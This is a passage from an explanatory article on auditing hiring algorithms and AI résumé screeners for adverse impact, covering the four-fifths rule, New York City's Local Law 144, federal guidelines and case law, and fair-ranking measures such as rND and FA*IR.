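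About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups in the table, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. That seems right for the number of affected positions, since many positions had too few applicants whose group was known to test. But fuller data could raise or lower the percentage. The study also does not establish that any employer broke the law, because the researchers had no measure of how well the scores predicted performance.

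The researchers also followed individuals across applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An impact ratio cannot detect this because it compares groups, not one person's results across jobs. When the researchers had Pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. Under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, someone would need about 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would be enough if the decisions were independent.

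According to a footnote in the study, some clients saw three categories instead of two, with "recommend" split into "recommend" and "highly recommend", sometimes in red, yellow and green. Others could have five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues say this does not affect their analysis, because they are mainly interested in rejections and the extra tiers sometimes subdivide the people who passed.

That is a fair answer for the applicants at the bottom, as long as 0.5 remains the lowest boundary, but it doesn't cover everyone else. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a pass rate of 58.2% leaves about 1,400 people recommended. An employer who can't interview that many might well start with the green ones, which would put the actual cut-off well above 0.5.

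The bell-curve model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The overall rates for white and Black applicants imply a gap of 0.15 standard deviations. The ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 if the top tier included 20% of white applicants, and to 0.77 if it included 10%. These figures depend on the assumed curves, and the researchers had no record of how recruiters used the tiers.

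### Changing the name on a résumé

Auditors of language models also use this ratio. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares Eightfold's match score with several general-purpose models on about 10,000 records. Its main accuracy measures cover every cut-off, but it calculates the impact ratio only with the cut-off at the median.

Other researchers test a model without real applicants by giving it two versions of a résumé that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, then comparing the results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses this design with 24,024 pairs of fictitious Black and white candidates for 6,006 real job postings.

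In a changed-name test, the résumés are identical except for the name, so a consistent difference in scores means the model is responding to the name. Applicant data can't establish this, because real groups may also differ in experience, education or the jobs they apply for. The test also avoids the problem of missing race data, since the researcher assigns every name.

A changed-name test misses any disadvantage that comes from the rest of the application. The Pymetrics models scored games and did not use names, so changing the names would not have affected their results, but applicant data still showed gaps between groups at dozens of positions. A résumé screener that marks people down for time out of work could likewise pass a changed-name test and still put women at a disadvantage.

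Names are also imprecise signals. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out that a name associated with a race can also suggest social class or be less familiar. They tested four models on profiles that differed only in name. In the hiring results that passed their statistical checks, profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest. The effects were small, at most 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls to the same model.

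Morla and colleagues also corrected a mistake in an earlier draft. They had compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and taken the larger spread as evidence of disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers.

Impact ratios have the same weakness when an auditor compares many groups. Suppose 14 groups of 100 people each have a true selection rate of 10%. By chance alone, the highest observed rate will typically be about 15% and the lowest about 5%, a ratio of one-third. This matters little for Eightfold, whose groups are very large, but a good deal for a single employer.

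In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) applied the four-fifths rule to the top ten résumés in a ranking. Language models wrote 100 résumés for each of five jobs, then produced nine variants of each résumé. The variants were meant to keep the same qualifications but combined different signs of sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, languages and distance from work. A text-matching model ranked each set of 100 against the job description.

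The researchers then found that between 84% and 92% of the original top ten stayed in the top ten, depending on the variant. They divided these figures by 100%, the figure for the original list compared with itself, and reported impact ratios of 0.84 to 0.92, all above the four-fifths threshold.

These are not ratios of selection rates, because the software ranked each variant only against other résumés of the same variant. In one set, for example, all 100 candidates were older women with a disability, so they were bound to fill all ten places. If the software had taken the same number of points off each of them, the order would have stayed the same and the ratio would have been a perfect 1.0. Reshuffling them at random would have lowered the ratio, even though it favors no one.

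The retention figures measure how much personal details change the order of candidates within a group. On average, candidates moved between 4.3 and 5.3 places. The researchers also compared scores, which would have revealed a uniform penalty, and found only small increases. But to compare selection rates, they would have had to put candidates from different groups in the same list.

The order in which a language model receives résumés can also affect its choice. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four models pairs of résumés in which one was stronger. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who always presented the men's résumés before the women's could mistake this effect for sex bias.

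A selection-rate ratio is also more informative when the auditor knows which candidates are better qualified. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, constructed résumés with a known correct ranking. Many models did not consistently pick the better candidate. When candidates were equally qualified, models did not reliably decline to choose, and they selected members of different groups at different rates. Differences in qualifications cannot explain these gaps, some of which favored historically marginalized groups.

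### Choosing the cut-off and the test data

The case for testing at a cut-off is strongest when an employer uses one. If a company interviews everyone the software labels "recommended" and rejects the others, the impact ratio measures the decision that matters to applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think people below the cut-off at Pymetrics were very likely to be rejected without human review because there were so many applications. Testing in advance also lets a vendor find a large gap between groups before it affects anyone.

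The vendor usually chooses the cut-off for the test, but the employer decides how far down the list to go. For the twenty-candidate list, a vendor could report just the balanced top ten. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most favorable results. They examined 116 audits under New York City's law and found some reports that gave results for the same tool and data at several cut-offs. Publishing all of these results is better than publishing only the most favorable one, but the reader still needs to know which cut-off the employer uses.

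Yashwant and colleagues call the equivalent practice with pass marks "threshold-shopping". They recommend fixing every threshold before seeing the results and running the test once, with settings that nobody can change afterward. The advice is sensible, although they also propose a second, looser set of thresholds for executives. They would always show the two sets together and label them as policy choices.

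Using test data can make the rule just as easy to pass. Among the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used data from real use of the software, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. In some cases the test scores came from a random-number generator. Random scores give every group roughly the same chance of being above the median, so a ratio close to 1 is not evidence that the software treats groups similarly. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

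BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), on Eightfold's AI Interviewer, still uses synthetic data for race, although its figures for sex come from real use. Synthetic data can help to check software when real records are scarce, but it can't show how the groups who actually apply will score unless it reproduces the relevant differences between them. A sample of real people can also be unrepresentative. Raghavan and colleagues note that an assessment may give different ratios for recent graduates in Michigan applying for sales jobs and for people in New York without a high school diploma applying to stock warehouses.

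As the Pymetrics study shows, pooling results across employers can also hide a gap, whether or not anyone intends it. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for HireVue tools probably included results from the same underlying analyses. An employer may therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

Missing data can make an audit inaccurate even when nobody has picked the sample to get a good result. Eightfold's audit left out about 75 million records, roughly three-quarters of the total, because the candidate's gender was unknown. For race it left out about 85%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far unknown applicants could change the published ratios. If they all belonged to whichever group was being checked, which the researchers acknowledge is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could fall below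 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

In the same collection, 53% of audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, which New York's law permits. Auditors may be able to choose a favorable cut-off or sample, but that does not show that most of them do. Requiring vendors to commit to a cut-off in advance would remove some of the temptation, but the result still would not apply to an employer who reads only the first page of the list.

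## How official rules treat scores and rankings

Civil service departments had been ranking candidates by exam score for decades when four US agencies wrote the Uniform Guidelines in 1978, long before hiring software existed. The guidelines include a paragraph on the evidence an employer needs before hiring in order of score, but they give no method for measuring adverse impact in the order itself. A federal court and New York City have since tried to provide one, in different ways.

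### Ranking and cut-offs in the Guidelines

Under section 5G (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008), an employer should have enough evidence to support ranking applicants by a test if ranking has a greater adverse impact than an appropriate pass/fail use of the same test. Evidence that would justify a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking.

Suppose an employer with four jobs to fill uses the twenty-candidate list, and a validity study supports a pass mark just below rank ten. Five men and five women pass. If the employer draws four of those ten by lot, it will on average hire two men and two women, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0 for women. If it hires the top four, who are all men, the ratio will be 0. To justify hiring the top four, the employer would need evidence that they are likely to do the job better than the other six who passed.

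Selective employers will often be in this position. In the earlier bell-curve example, group B's ratio is 0.84 when the pass mark is group A's average. It stays at 0.84 if the employer draws lots among those who pass, but falls to 0.61 if the employer hires only the top 2% of group A and anyone in group B with equally high scores.

EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official questions and answers first issued in 1979, explains what evidence the agencies wanted. An employer using statistics to justify ranking has to show that people with higher scores are likely to perform better on the job. A study showing only that a pass mark screens out probable failures does not justify ranking those who pass.

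In one of their examples, a warehouse job requires lifting 50 pounds. The employer can reject applicants who can't lift that much, but it can't rank the rest by how much they can lift unless lifting more would make them better at the job. In another example, the employer can rank applicants for a typing pool by their typing scores, because typing is most of the work and a faster, more accurate typist produces more.

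This distinction matters for software that learns from current employees. The Pymetrics models described earlier learned to tell a company's employees from random profiles. A model could do that well without showing whether an applicant who scores 0.9 will outperform one who scores 0.6. The employer would need separate evidence for that, such as records of how people hired with different scores later performed.

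The agencies also expected employers to use the same weights as in the study that validated the test. Under this standard, a vendor that reduces one feature's weight to improve an impact ratio would need to check the new version's validity. The employer remains responsible even when a consultant or employment agency runs the test.

Under Section 5H, cut-off scores should normally be reasonable and consistent with the proficiency that an employer expects of its workforce. An employer that ranks applicants by a properly validated test may set a higher cut-off if those below it would have little or no chance of getting the job anyway, but it should consider the degree of adverse impact. The median score used in many vendors' audits has no such basis, because roughly half of the applicants will score above it whether the field is strong or weak.

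The 1979 answers use the ratio of selection rates to measure adverse impact. A ranking affects that ratio only by influencing whom the employer selects.

This makes section 5G hard to apply. The employer must know whether ranking has more adverse impact than a pass mark would. An employer that has always hired from the top of the list has no record of what would have happened with a pass mark. It can simulate the result, as in the example above, but it must first decide where to set the pass mark and how to choose among the people who passed.

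### The bottom line and *Connecticut v. Teal*

The agencies started with the final outcome of a hiring process, which they called the "bottom line" approach. In the questions and answers, they described it as a way to direct limited resources at the most serious offenders, not as a rule of law. The EEOC did not apply it to individual complaints.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a good final outcome was no defense in court either. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to welfare eligibility supervisor to pass a written test. It then chose among those who passed based on their past work, supervisors' recommendations and, roughly, seniority.

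| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Impact ratio of the group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 (Black candidates) |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 0.59 (white candidates) |

Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The Court held, five to four, that the promotion figures did not defeat their claim, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete. Promoting other Black employees did not make up for a test that may have unjustifiably excluded these four.

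An employer therefore can't necessarily defend a ranking by pointing to balanced hires. But the employees in *Teal* were excluded once they failed, whereas a ranking leaves everyone on the list, so an employer could argue that a low rank is not the same kind of barrier. That argument is weak if recruiters never read past the first page of 25 candidates, because ranking 26th then has the same effect as failing. It is stronger if they read every application and treat the score as one factor among several.

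### The New York firefighter examinations

In *United States v. City of New York* (2009), a federal court considered both a pass mark and a ranking. The city gave written exams to aspiring firefighters in 1999 and 2002. It rejected those who scored below the pass mark and ranked the rest using their written scores and a physical test. The Justice Department sued, and the Vulcan Society, an organization of Black firefighters, joined the case.

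Judge Nicholas Garaufis accepted a comparison of pass rates for the pass mark, with the gap expressed in standard deviations as in the z-test described earlier. For the ordering, he accepted a comparison of the groups' average ranks on the hiring list, also in standard deviations.

| Exam | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Black candidates' impact ratio | Gap in pass rates, in standard deviations | Gap in average rank | Gap in average rank, in standard deviations |
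|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 89.9% | 60.3% | 0.67 | 33.9 | 630 places | 6.5 |
| 2002 | 97.2% | 85.4% | 0.88 | 21.8 | 974 places | 9.7 |

The second exam's pass mark satisfied the four-fifths rule because nearly everyone passed, but Black candidates were about five times as likely to fail as white candidates. Garaufis found that the pass mark and the ranking each had a disparate impact in both exams.

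The test of average rank needs no cut-off. Even if race had nothing to do with the order, the two averages would differ somewhat by chance. On these lists, the standard deviation of that difference was about 100 places, so gaps of 630 and 974 were far too large to be explained by chance.

On the twenty-candidate list, the men's average rank is 9.2 and the women's is 11.8. If the order were random, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 2.65 places. The actual gap of 2.6 places is therefore 0.98 standard deviations, well short of statistical significance.

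Average rank also can't show where on the list the gap occurs. Consider a different order for the same number of men and women:

M W M W M W M W M W M M M W M M W W W W

The averages are again 9.2 and 11.8, but now the top four include two women and the bottom four are all women. An employer hiring four people would get very different results from the two lists, although the test does not distinguish between them.

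Rank mattered even to people who eventually got the job, because the city worked through each list over several years and lower-ranked candidates could lose pay and seniority while waiting. A final count of hires would not show this delay. The court later allowed claims from people the city had hired late as well as from those it had never hired.

For the remedy, the court also had to work out how many jobs the disparities represented. It provided for up to 293 priority hires, 186 Black and 107 Hispanic, in line with estimates of how many more the city would have hired without the disparities.

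The city lost on validity too. Garaufis applied *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission*, a 1980 appeals court decision that, like section 5G, requires stronger evidence for ranking than for a pass mark. A small difference in scores may not reflect a difference in ability. The city had not adequately shown that candidates with higher scores would make better firefighters, or that its pass marks separated qualified candidates from unqualified ones.

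### New York City's median test

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, comes with a formula for scores. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias within the year before using them. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the formulas. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates the usual ratio of selection rates. For a tool that scores them, the calculation is:

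scoring rate = members of the group who score above the sample median ÷ all members of the group with a score

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group ÷ highest scoring rate of any group

The department lists rankings among the outputs that the law covers but has no separate formula for them. If an auditor treats rank as a score, everyone in the first half of the list counts as selected. The twenty-candidate list would then get a perfect 1.0, even though the top four candidates are all men.

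Auditors must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The 1979 questions and answers did not require comparing combined groups. The agencies thought that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a combined group such as Black women.

The department's first draft, in 2022, used the ratio of average scores instead. That ratio depends on where the scale starts. If one group averages 60 points and another 75, the ratio is 0.80. Adding 100 points to everyone's score raises the ratio to 0.91 without changing anything about the candidates. The median formula avoids this problem because adding the same number to every score leaves the same people above the median.

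The bell-curve model shows how large a difference the median formula tolerates. Suppose that two groups of equal size have the same spread of scores, and that B's average is d standard deviations below A's. The median of the combined scores is then halfway between the two averages, so:

scoring rate of A = Φ(d/2)

scoring rate of B = 1 − Φ(d/2)

impact ratio of B = [1 − Φ(d/2)] ÷ Φ(d/2)

If d is 0.2, about 54% of A and 46% of B score above the median, and the ratio is 0.85. The ratio is exactly 0.8 when Φ(d/2) is 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.556, which makes d about 0.28. Only a larger gap produces a ratio below four-fifths. The table compares this result with the one a more selective employer would get from the same scores.

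| Gap between averages, in standard deviations | B's ratio at the median | B's ratio if 10% of A are selected | B's ratio if 2% of A are selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

With a gap of 0.28, a tool has a ratio of about 0.8 at the median but less than 0.5 for an employer that selects 2% of group A. Where scores follow curves like these, the median overstates the ratio that an employer with few places to fill will get.

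Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that neither the averages in the first draft nor the median in the final rule captures differences across the whole range of scores. They proposed two alternatives that do, and found in invented examples and real recruitment data that the city's measures could understate bias. Their employer, Holistic AI, sells bias audits and so has an interest in how the city defines them, but the twenty-candidate list shows that the objection is sound.

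### Compliance and enforcement in New York

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a claim under another law. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

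The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition. An employer whose recruiters read down a ranked list can say that the recruiters make the decision, and an outsider who finds no audit on its website can't tell whether the law required one.

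The city has done little to find out. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in roughly the first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### The federal position in December 2026

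The EEOC issued guidance on adverse impact in hiring software in May 2023, when Burrows chaired the agency. It reused a worked example from the 1979 answers, in which an employer selects 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. In the 2023 version, the applicants took a personality test scored by an algorithm, and those selected advanced to the next round. The example fits software with a cut-off, but the agency gave no method for a ranking. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025.

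That April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC has since decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the commission, denounced the agency's enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can be biased.

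In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel criticized the validation rules, including the requirement in section 5G for evidence of both validity and utility. The office counted between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the kind of study, and argued that such burdens push employers toward decisions based on race.

The opinion requires only that a practice rationally serve a business purpose. That is nearly the opposite of the Justice Department's position in 1979, when it and the other agencies wrote that a merely rational relationship between a test and a job did not satisfy Title VII. If courts accept the new reading, the distinction between ranking and pass/fail use will matter much less, because an employer can almost always give a plausible reason for preferring the candidate with the higher score.

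The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). Olatunde Johnson and Pauline Kim, who wrote with Raghavan about the limits of the four-fifths rule, argue in reply that the Justice Department has mischaracterized the standard of proof and misconstrued the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Their reading of the statute's text seems stronger, because Congress required employers to "demonstrate" business necessity, which is hard to reconcile with presuming it.

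The Guidelines may not last much longer. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the agency sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. The agenda's dates are only estimates, and the Guidelines remain in place until a final rule takes effect.

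The EEOC is separately handling the record-keeping requirements, including the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. It must invite public comment before it can drop these requirements. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) explains that Title VII lets the agency make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule and sections 5G and 5H are interpretations, which courts have been free to follow or not.

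If the EEOC rescinded the Guidelines, Title VII would not change, nor would the way other agencies interpret the Guidelines. The agencies' 1979 answers expressly allowed an employer to rank applicants if its evidence supported ranking, even if another method of using the test had less adverse impact. Without the Guidelines, employers would be relieved of a burden and could still defend ranking as a business necessity, but they would lose official guidance on how to do so. Ogletree Deakins considers it an open question whether courts will keep using the same validation principles, and advises employers to keep their records.

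The Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about the role of disparate impact in proving intentional discrimination. Parents claim that the Maryland district designed a neutral-looking admissions policy for four selective middle schools to disadvantage Asian American students. A court dismissed the case because those students' share of admissions was no lower than their share of applicants, according to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026).

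This comparison is close to an impact ratio:

share of those admitted ÷ share of applicants = group's admission rate ÷ admission rate for everyone

Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants and 33% of those admitted. Dividing the second share by the first gives 1.1, so the claim would fail under the lower court's test, even if the group had made up 45% of those admitted under the previous policy. Somin (2026), whose wife represented the plaintiffs in a similar earlier case, objects in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that this approach would permit deliberate discrimination.

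The parents' claim is under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, not Title VII, so the Court need not address the four-fifths rule. But the ruling could affect how courts use disparate impact in employment cases, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

### State and European rules

Employers also have to consider state law. California's employment regulations adopt the 1978 Guidelines by reference, so section 5G could remain relevant there after the EEOC abandons it.

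The European Union's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and requires providers of such software to examine their training data for possible bias. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio and no formula for calculating one in a ranked list.

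## Requiring minimum representation at every depth of the list

New York City's median formula and the average-rank test in the firefighter case would both miss the four men at the top of the twenty-candidate list. Most computer scientists who work on fair ranking instead count each group's members in many prefixes. A prefix is any unbroken run of candidates that starts at rank 1, such as the first four or the first ten.

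The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives an example in which four men and four women apply to a university that will interview the top four. The four highest scorers are, in order, two men, a woman and a man. To give women half of the interviews, the university replaces the last man, who has 10 points, with a woman who has 8. But it interviews in order and might stop early, so it may also want women to make up half of the first two. In that case it moves a woman with 11 points above a man with 12. Both requirements are representation constraints, which set a minimum or maximum number of a group's members in one or more prefixes of the list, such as its first two places.

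### Comparing shares at successive depths

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed three measures that compare a group's share of each prefix with its share of the whole list. The simplest is the normalized discounted difference, or rND. For women on a list of N people, it is:

rND = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ (1 ÷ log₂ i) × |women in the top i ÷ i − women on the list ÷ N|

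The sum runs over i = 10, 20, 30 and so on to the end of the list. Dividing by log₂ i gives less weight to greater depths, so a gap in the top ten counts twice as much as the same gap in the top 100. Z is the largest total possible for a list of that length and composition, so the result is always between 0 and 1. It is 0 when women have the same share at every depth checked.

The twenty-candidate list gets a perfect 0, because women make up half of the top ten and half of all twenty. Checking every five ranks instead of every ten would give it a score of 0.34, nearly all of it from the top five, which include only one woman.

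Chance also affects the score. If someone shuffled the twenty candidates, the top ten would contain exactly five women only 34% of the time, so most random orders would score above 0. The formula has no threshold that separates a gap that chance could easily produce from one worth investigating.

The second measure, rRD, compares the ratio of women to men at each depth. The third, rKL, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another, and it can handle more than two groups. Researchers still use it, for instance in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026). Its values can differ greatly from those of rND. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked criminal defendants by number of prior arrests and compared Black defendants with the rest, rND was 0.23 and rKL was 0.04, and neither value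 shows how serious the gap is.

Another weakness, noted in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022), is that none of the three measures distinguishes over-representation from under-representation. If every man on the twenty-candidate list became a woman and every woman a man, rND would stay the same, although the list would now begin with four women.

### Finding the best order within set limits

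A measure describes a list but does not tell an employer how to change it. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, start from limits that the user chooses. For each group g and each prefix of length k, there is a lower bound L and an upper bound U:

L(k, g) ≤ members of group g in the top k ≤ U(k, g)

The software looks for the order with the highest total value among those that meet these limits. Each candidate adds an amount that depends on score and rank, commonly the score divided by log₂(rank + 1). Suppose the man at rank four on the twenty-candidate list has 90 points, the woman at rank five has 88, and a rule requires a woman in the top four. A point adds 0.431 to the total at rank four and 0.387 at rank five, so swapping the two lowers the total by 2 × (0.431 − 0.387), or about 0.09, out of several hundred.

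Celis and colleagues mainly studied how hard it is to find the best order. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, a computer can do it quickly. If the limits are all maximums, it can fill the list from the top, each time taking the best remaining candidate who wouldn't break a limit.

The problem becomes much harder when limits apply to several traits at once, such as sex, race and age. Celis and colleagues proved that when candidates can have three or more of these traits, even deciding whether any order meets all the limits is NP-hard. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently. Celis and colleagues left open the question of how hard the problem is with two traits per candidate.

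Celis and colleagues also gave an exact method whose running time depends on the number of different combinations of traits. It is fast for a few combinations, but two sexes and seven racial categories make 14, and for a list of twenty places the running time would grow with 20¹⁴, about 1.6 quintillion. Their faster approximate method guarantees only a fraction of the best possible value (a fifth if candidates have up to three traits) and can exceed the maximums by a factor of two. These are worst cases, and they expected better results in practice. A hiring list with a few dozen places and loose limits may cause no trouble.

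Celis and colleagues had webpages and images in mind. They warn that ranking people would need further thought, because two people with the same score could have different chances of being near the top depending on their group. They also leave it to the user to set the limits, such as how many women in the top ten would be enough.

### A statistical test for every prefix

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) answers that question with a significance test. The user chooses a protected group, such as women, that the rule is meant to safeguard. The user also sets p, the target share for that group, and α, the accepted risk of rejecting a fair list.

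1. Imagine filling the list by tossing a coin that comes up "woman" with probability p, and treat any list produced this way as fair.
2. For each prefix of length k, count the women, w, and calculate the chance that k tosses would produce w women or fewer:

   F(w; k, p) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to w

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. If F is α or less, the prefix fails. The smallest number of women that passes at each k is the minimum for that prefix, and a list is checked against a table of these minimums. Individual prefixes need a stricter level than α, because a list with many prefixes has many chances to fail by luck. If the list still fails, it is reordered to meet the minimums.

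With a target of 0.5 and an α of 0.1, the top three candidates in the twenty-candidate list can all be men, because three tosses produce no women 12.5% of the time. The top four must include at least one woman, because four tosses produce no women 6.25% of the time, which is below 10%.

| Prefix | Women on the list | Minimum without correction | Minimum with correction for ten prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
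| Top 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Top 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Top 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Without the correction, the list fails only at rank four. But ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 132 of them break at least one of the uncorrected minimums. The uncorrected test would therefore reject 12.9% of fair lists, more than the 10% that the user agreed to.

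The correction lowers the level for each prefix until the overall share of fair lists rejected is acceptable. That share falls in jumps because the minimums are whole numbers of people. The next table of minimums rejects 11.1% of fair lists, and the one after that rejects 7.5%. A user who wants to stay at or below 10% therefore has to use the 7.5% table, shown in the right-hand column. The twenty-candidate list passes under that table.

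This case is borderline, and a different rounding rule reverses the result. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020) improved the correction for short lists in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*. They look for the table whose rejection rate is closest to the target. Here the closest rate is 11.1%, and the table with that rate still requires a woman in the top four, so a list with four men at the top fails.

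### How deep to test

The result also depends on how many prefixes the user tests. If the test stops at rank nine, it can require a woman in the top four and still reject only 9.4% of fair lists, so the twenty-candidate list fails under either rounding rule. Extending the test to rank ten lets the list pass under the stricter rule, although the candidate at rank ten is a woman. FA\*IR doesn't count selections at a single cut-off, but the user still has to choose how many ranks to test.

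The more ranks the test covers, the further down the list the first woman can appear. With a target of one-half and an overall α of 0.1, Zehlike and colleagues calculated that each prefix should be tested at a significance level of about 0.021 if the test covers 100 ranks, and about 0.010 if it covers 1,000. The first woman is then required by rank six in the shorter test and rank seven in the longer one, so a list of 1,000 people could pass with only men in the top six. It therefore makes sense to test only as far down as recruiters are likely to read, if the employer knows how far that is.

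A vendor that runs many searches has better evidence than any single list. Four men at the top of one list could easily be luck, but luck would not plausibly explain a third of the vendor's lists starting that way if half of the candidates were women. FA\*IR tests each list separately, so it can pass every list and miss the pattern.

The coin is also a poor model of a small group of applicants. Once four men have taken the top places on the twenty-candidate list, six men and ten women remain, so the probability that a random draw picks a woman next is 10/16, not 1/2. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with random draws from the actual pool, which lowers the calculated chance of four men at the top from 6.25% to 4.3%.

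Their method gives the share of random orders that do at least as badly as the real one at some prefix. For the twenty-candidate list, that share is 7.5% if the test covers the first ten prefixes and 12.3% if it covers all twenty, so at the 10% level the list fails the first test and passes the second. Drawing from the real pool is the better model when the pool is known, but the tester still has to choose how many prefixes to cover.

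Cartier van Dissel and colleagues tried both models on student rankings at an elite university. In one ranking of 56 students, those from low-income families made up 58% of the list but were under-represented in most of the upper ranks. Only 4.1% of random orders were as extreme, and both models rejected the ranking. In another cohort, women were over-represented, and everyone in roughly the bottom 30% of the list was a man. The new model rejected this ranking too, with a figure of 1.7%, but the coin model accepted it. When candidates are drawn from a fixed pool, a group with more than its share of the top must have less than its share of the bottom.

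### Reordering the list and what it costs

When a list fails, FA\*IR puts the protected candidates and the others in separate queues, each ordered by score, and fills the ranks from the top. If the table requires another protected candidate at a given rank, the software takes the first person in the protected queue. Otherwise it takes the higher-scoring of the two people at the front of the queues.

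For the twenty-candidate list with the uncorrected minimums, the software takes the first three men, then the highest-scoring woman, then the fourth man. After that, the original order meets every minimum, so the only change is that the people at ranks four and five trade places. The top ten still contain five women, but three would have been enough, because the minimums are the lowest numbers consistent with the target and are well below the target itself on a short list.

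Zehlike and colleagues proved that this procedure does as little harm as possible, where harm is measured by how the worst-treated person fares. Among orders that meet the minimums and keep each group in score order, the procedure first minimizes the largest score gap between someone left out and a lower-scoring person included. It then minimizes the largest score gap between someone on the list and a lower-scoring person ranked above them.

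They tested FA\*IR on four sources of data, and the table shows some of the results. The loss of ranking quality is the percentage fall in the sum of the scores after each is divided by log₂(rank + 1), as in the earlier example.

| List | Protected group | Target share | Share before | Share after | Loss of ranking quality | Places lost by the person treated worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, top 1,000 | African Americans | 50% | 25% | 46% | 1.4% | 319 |
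| Credit applicants, top 100 | People under 35 | 60% | 24% | 50% | 0.9% | 30 |
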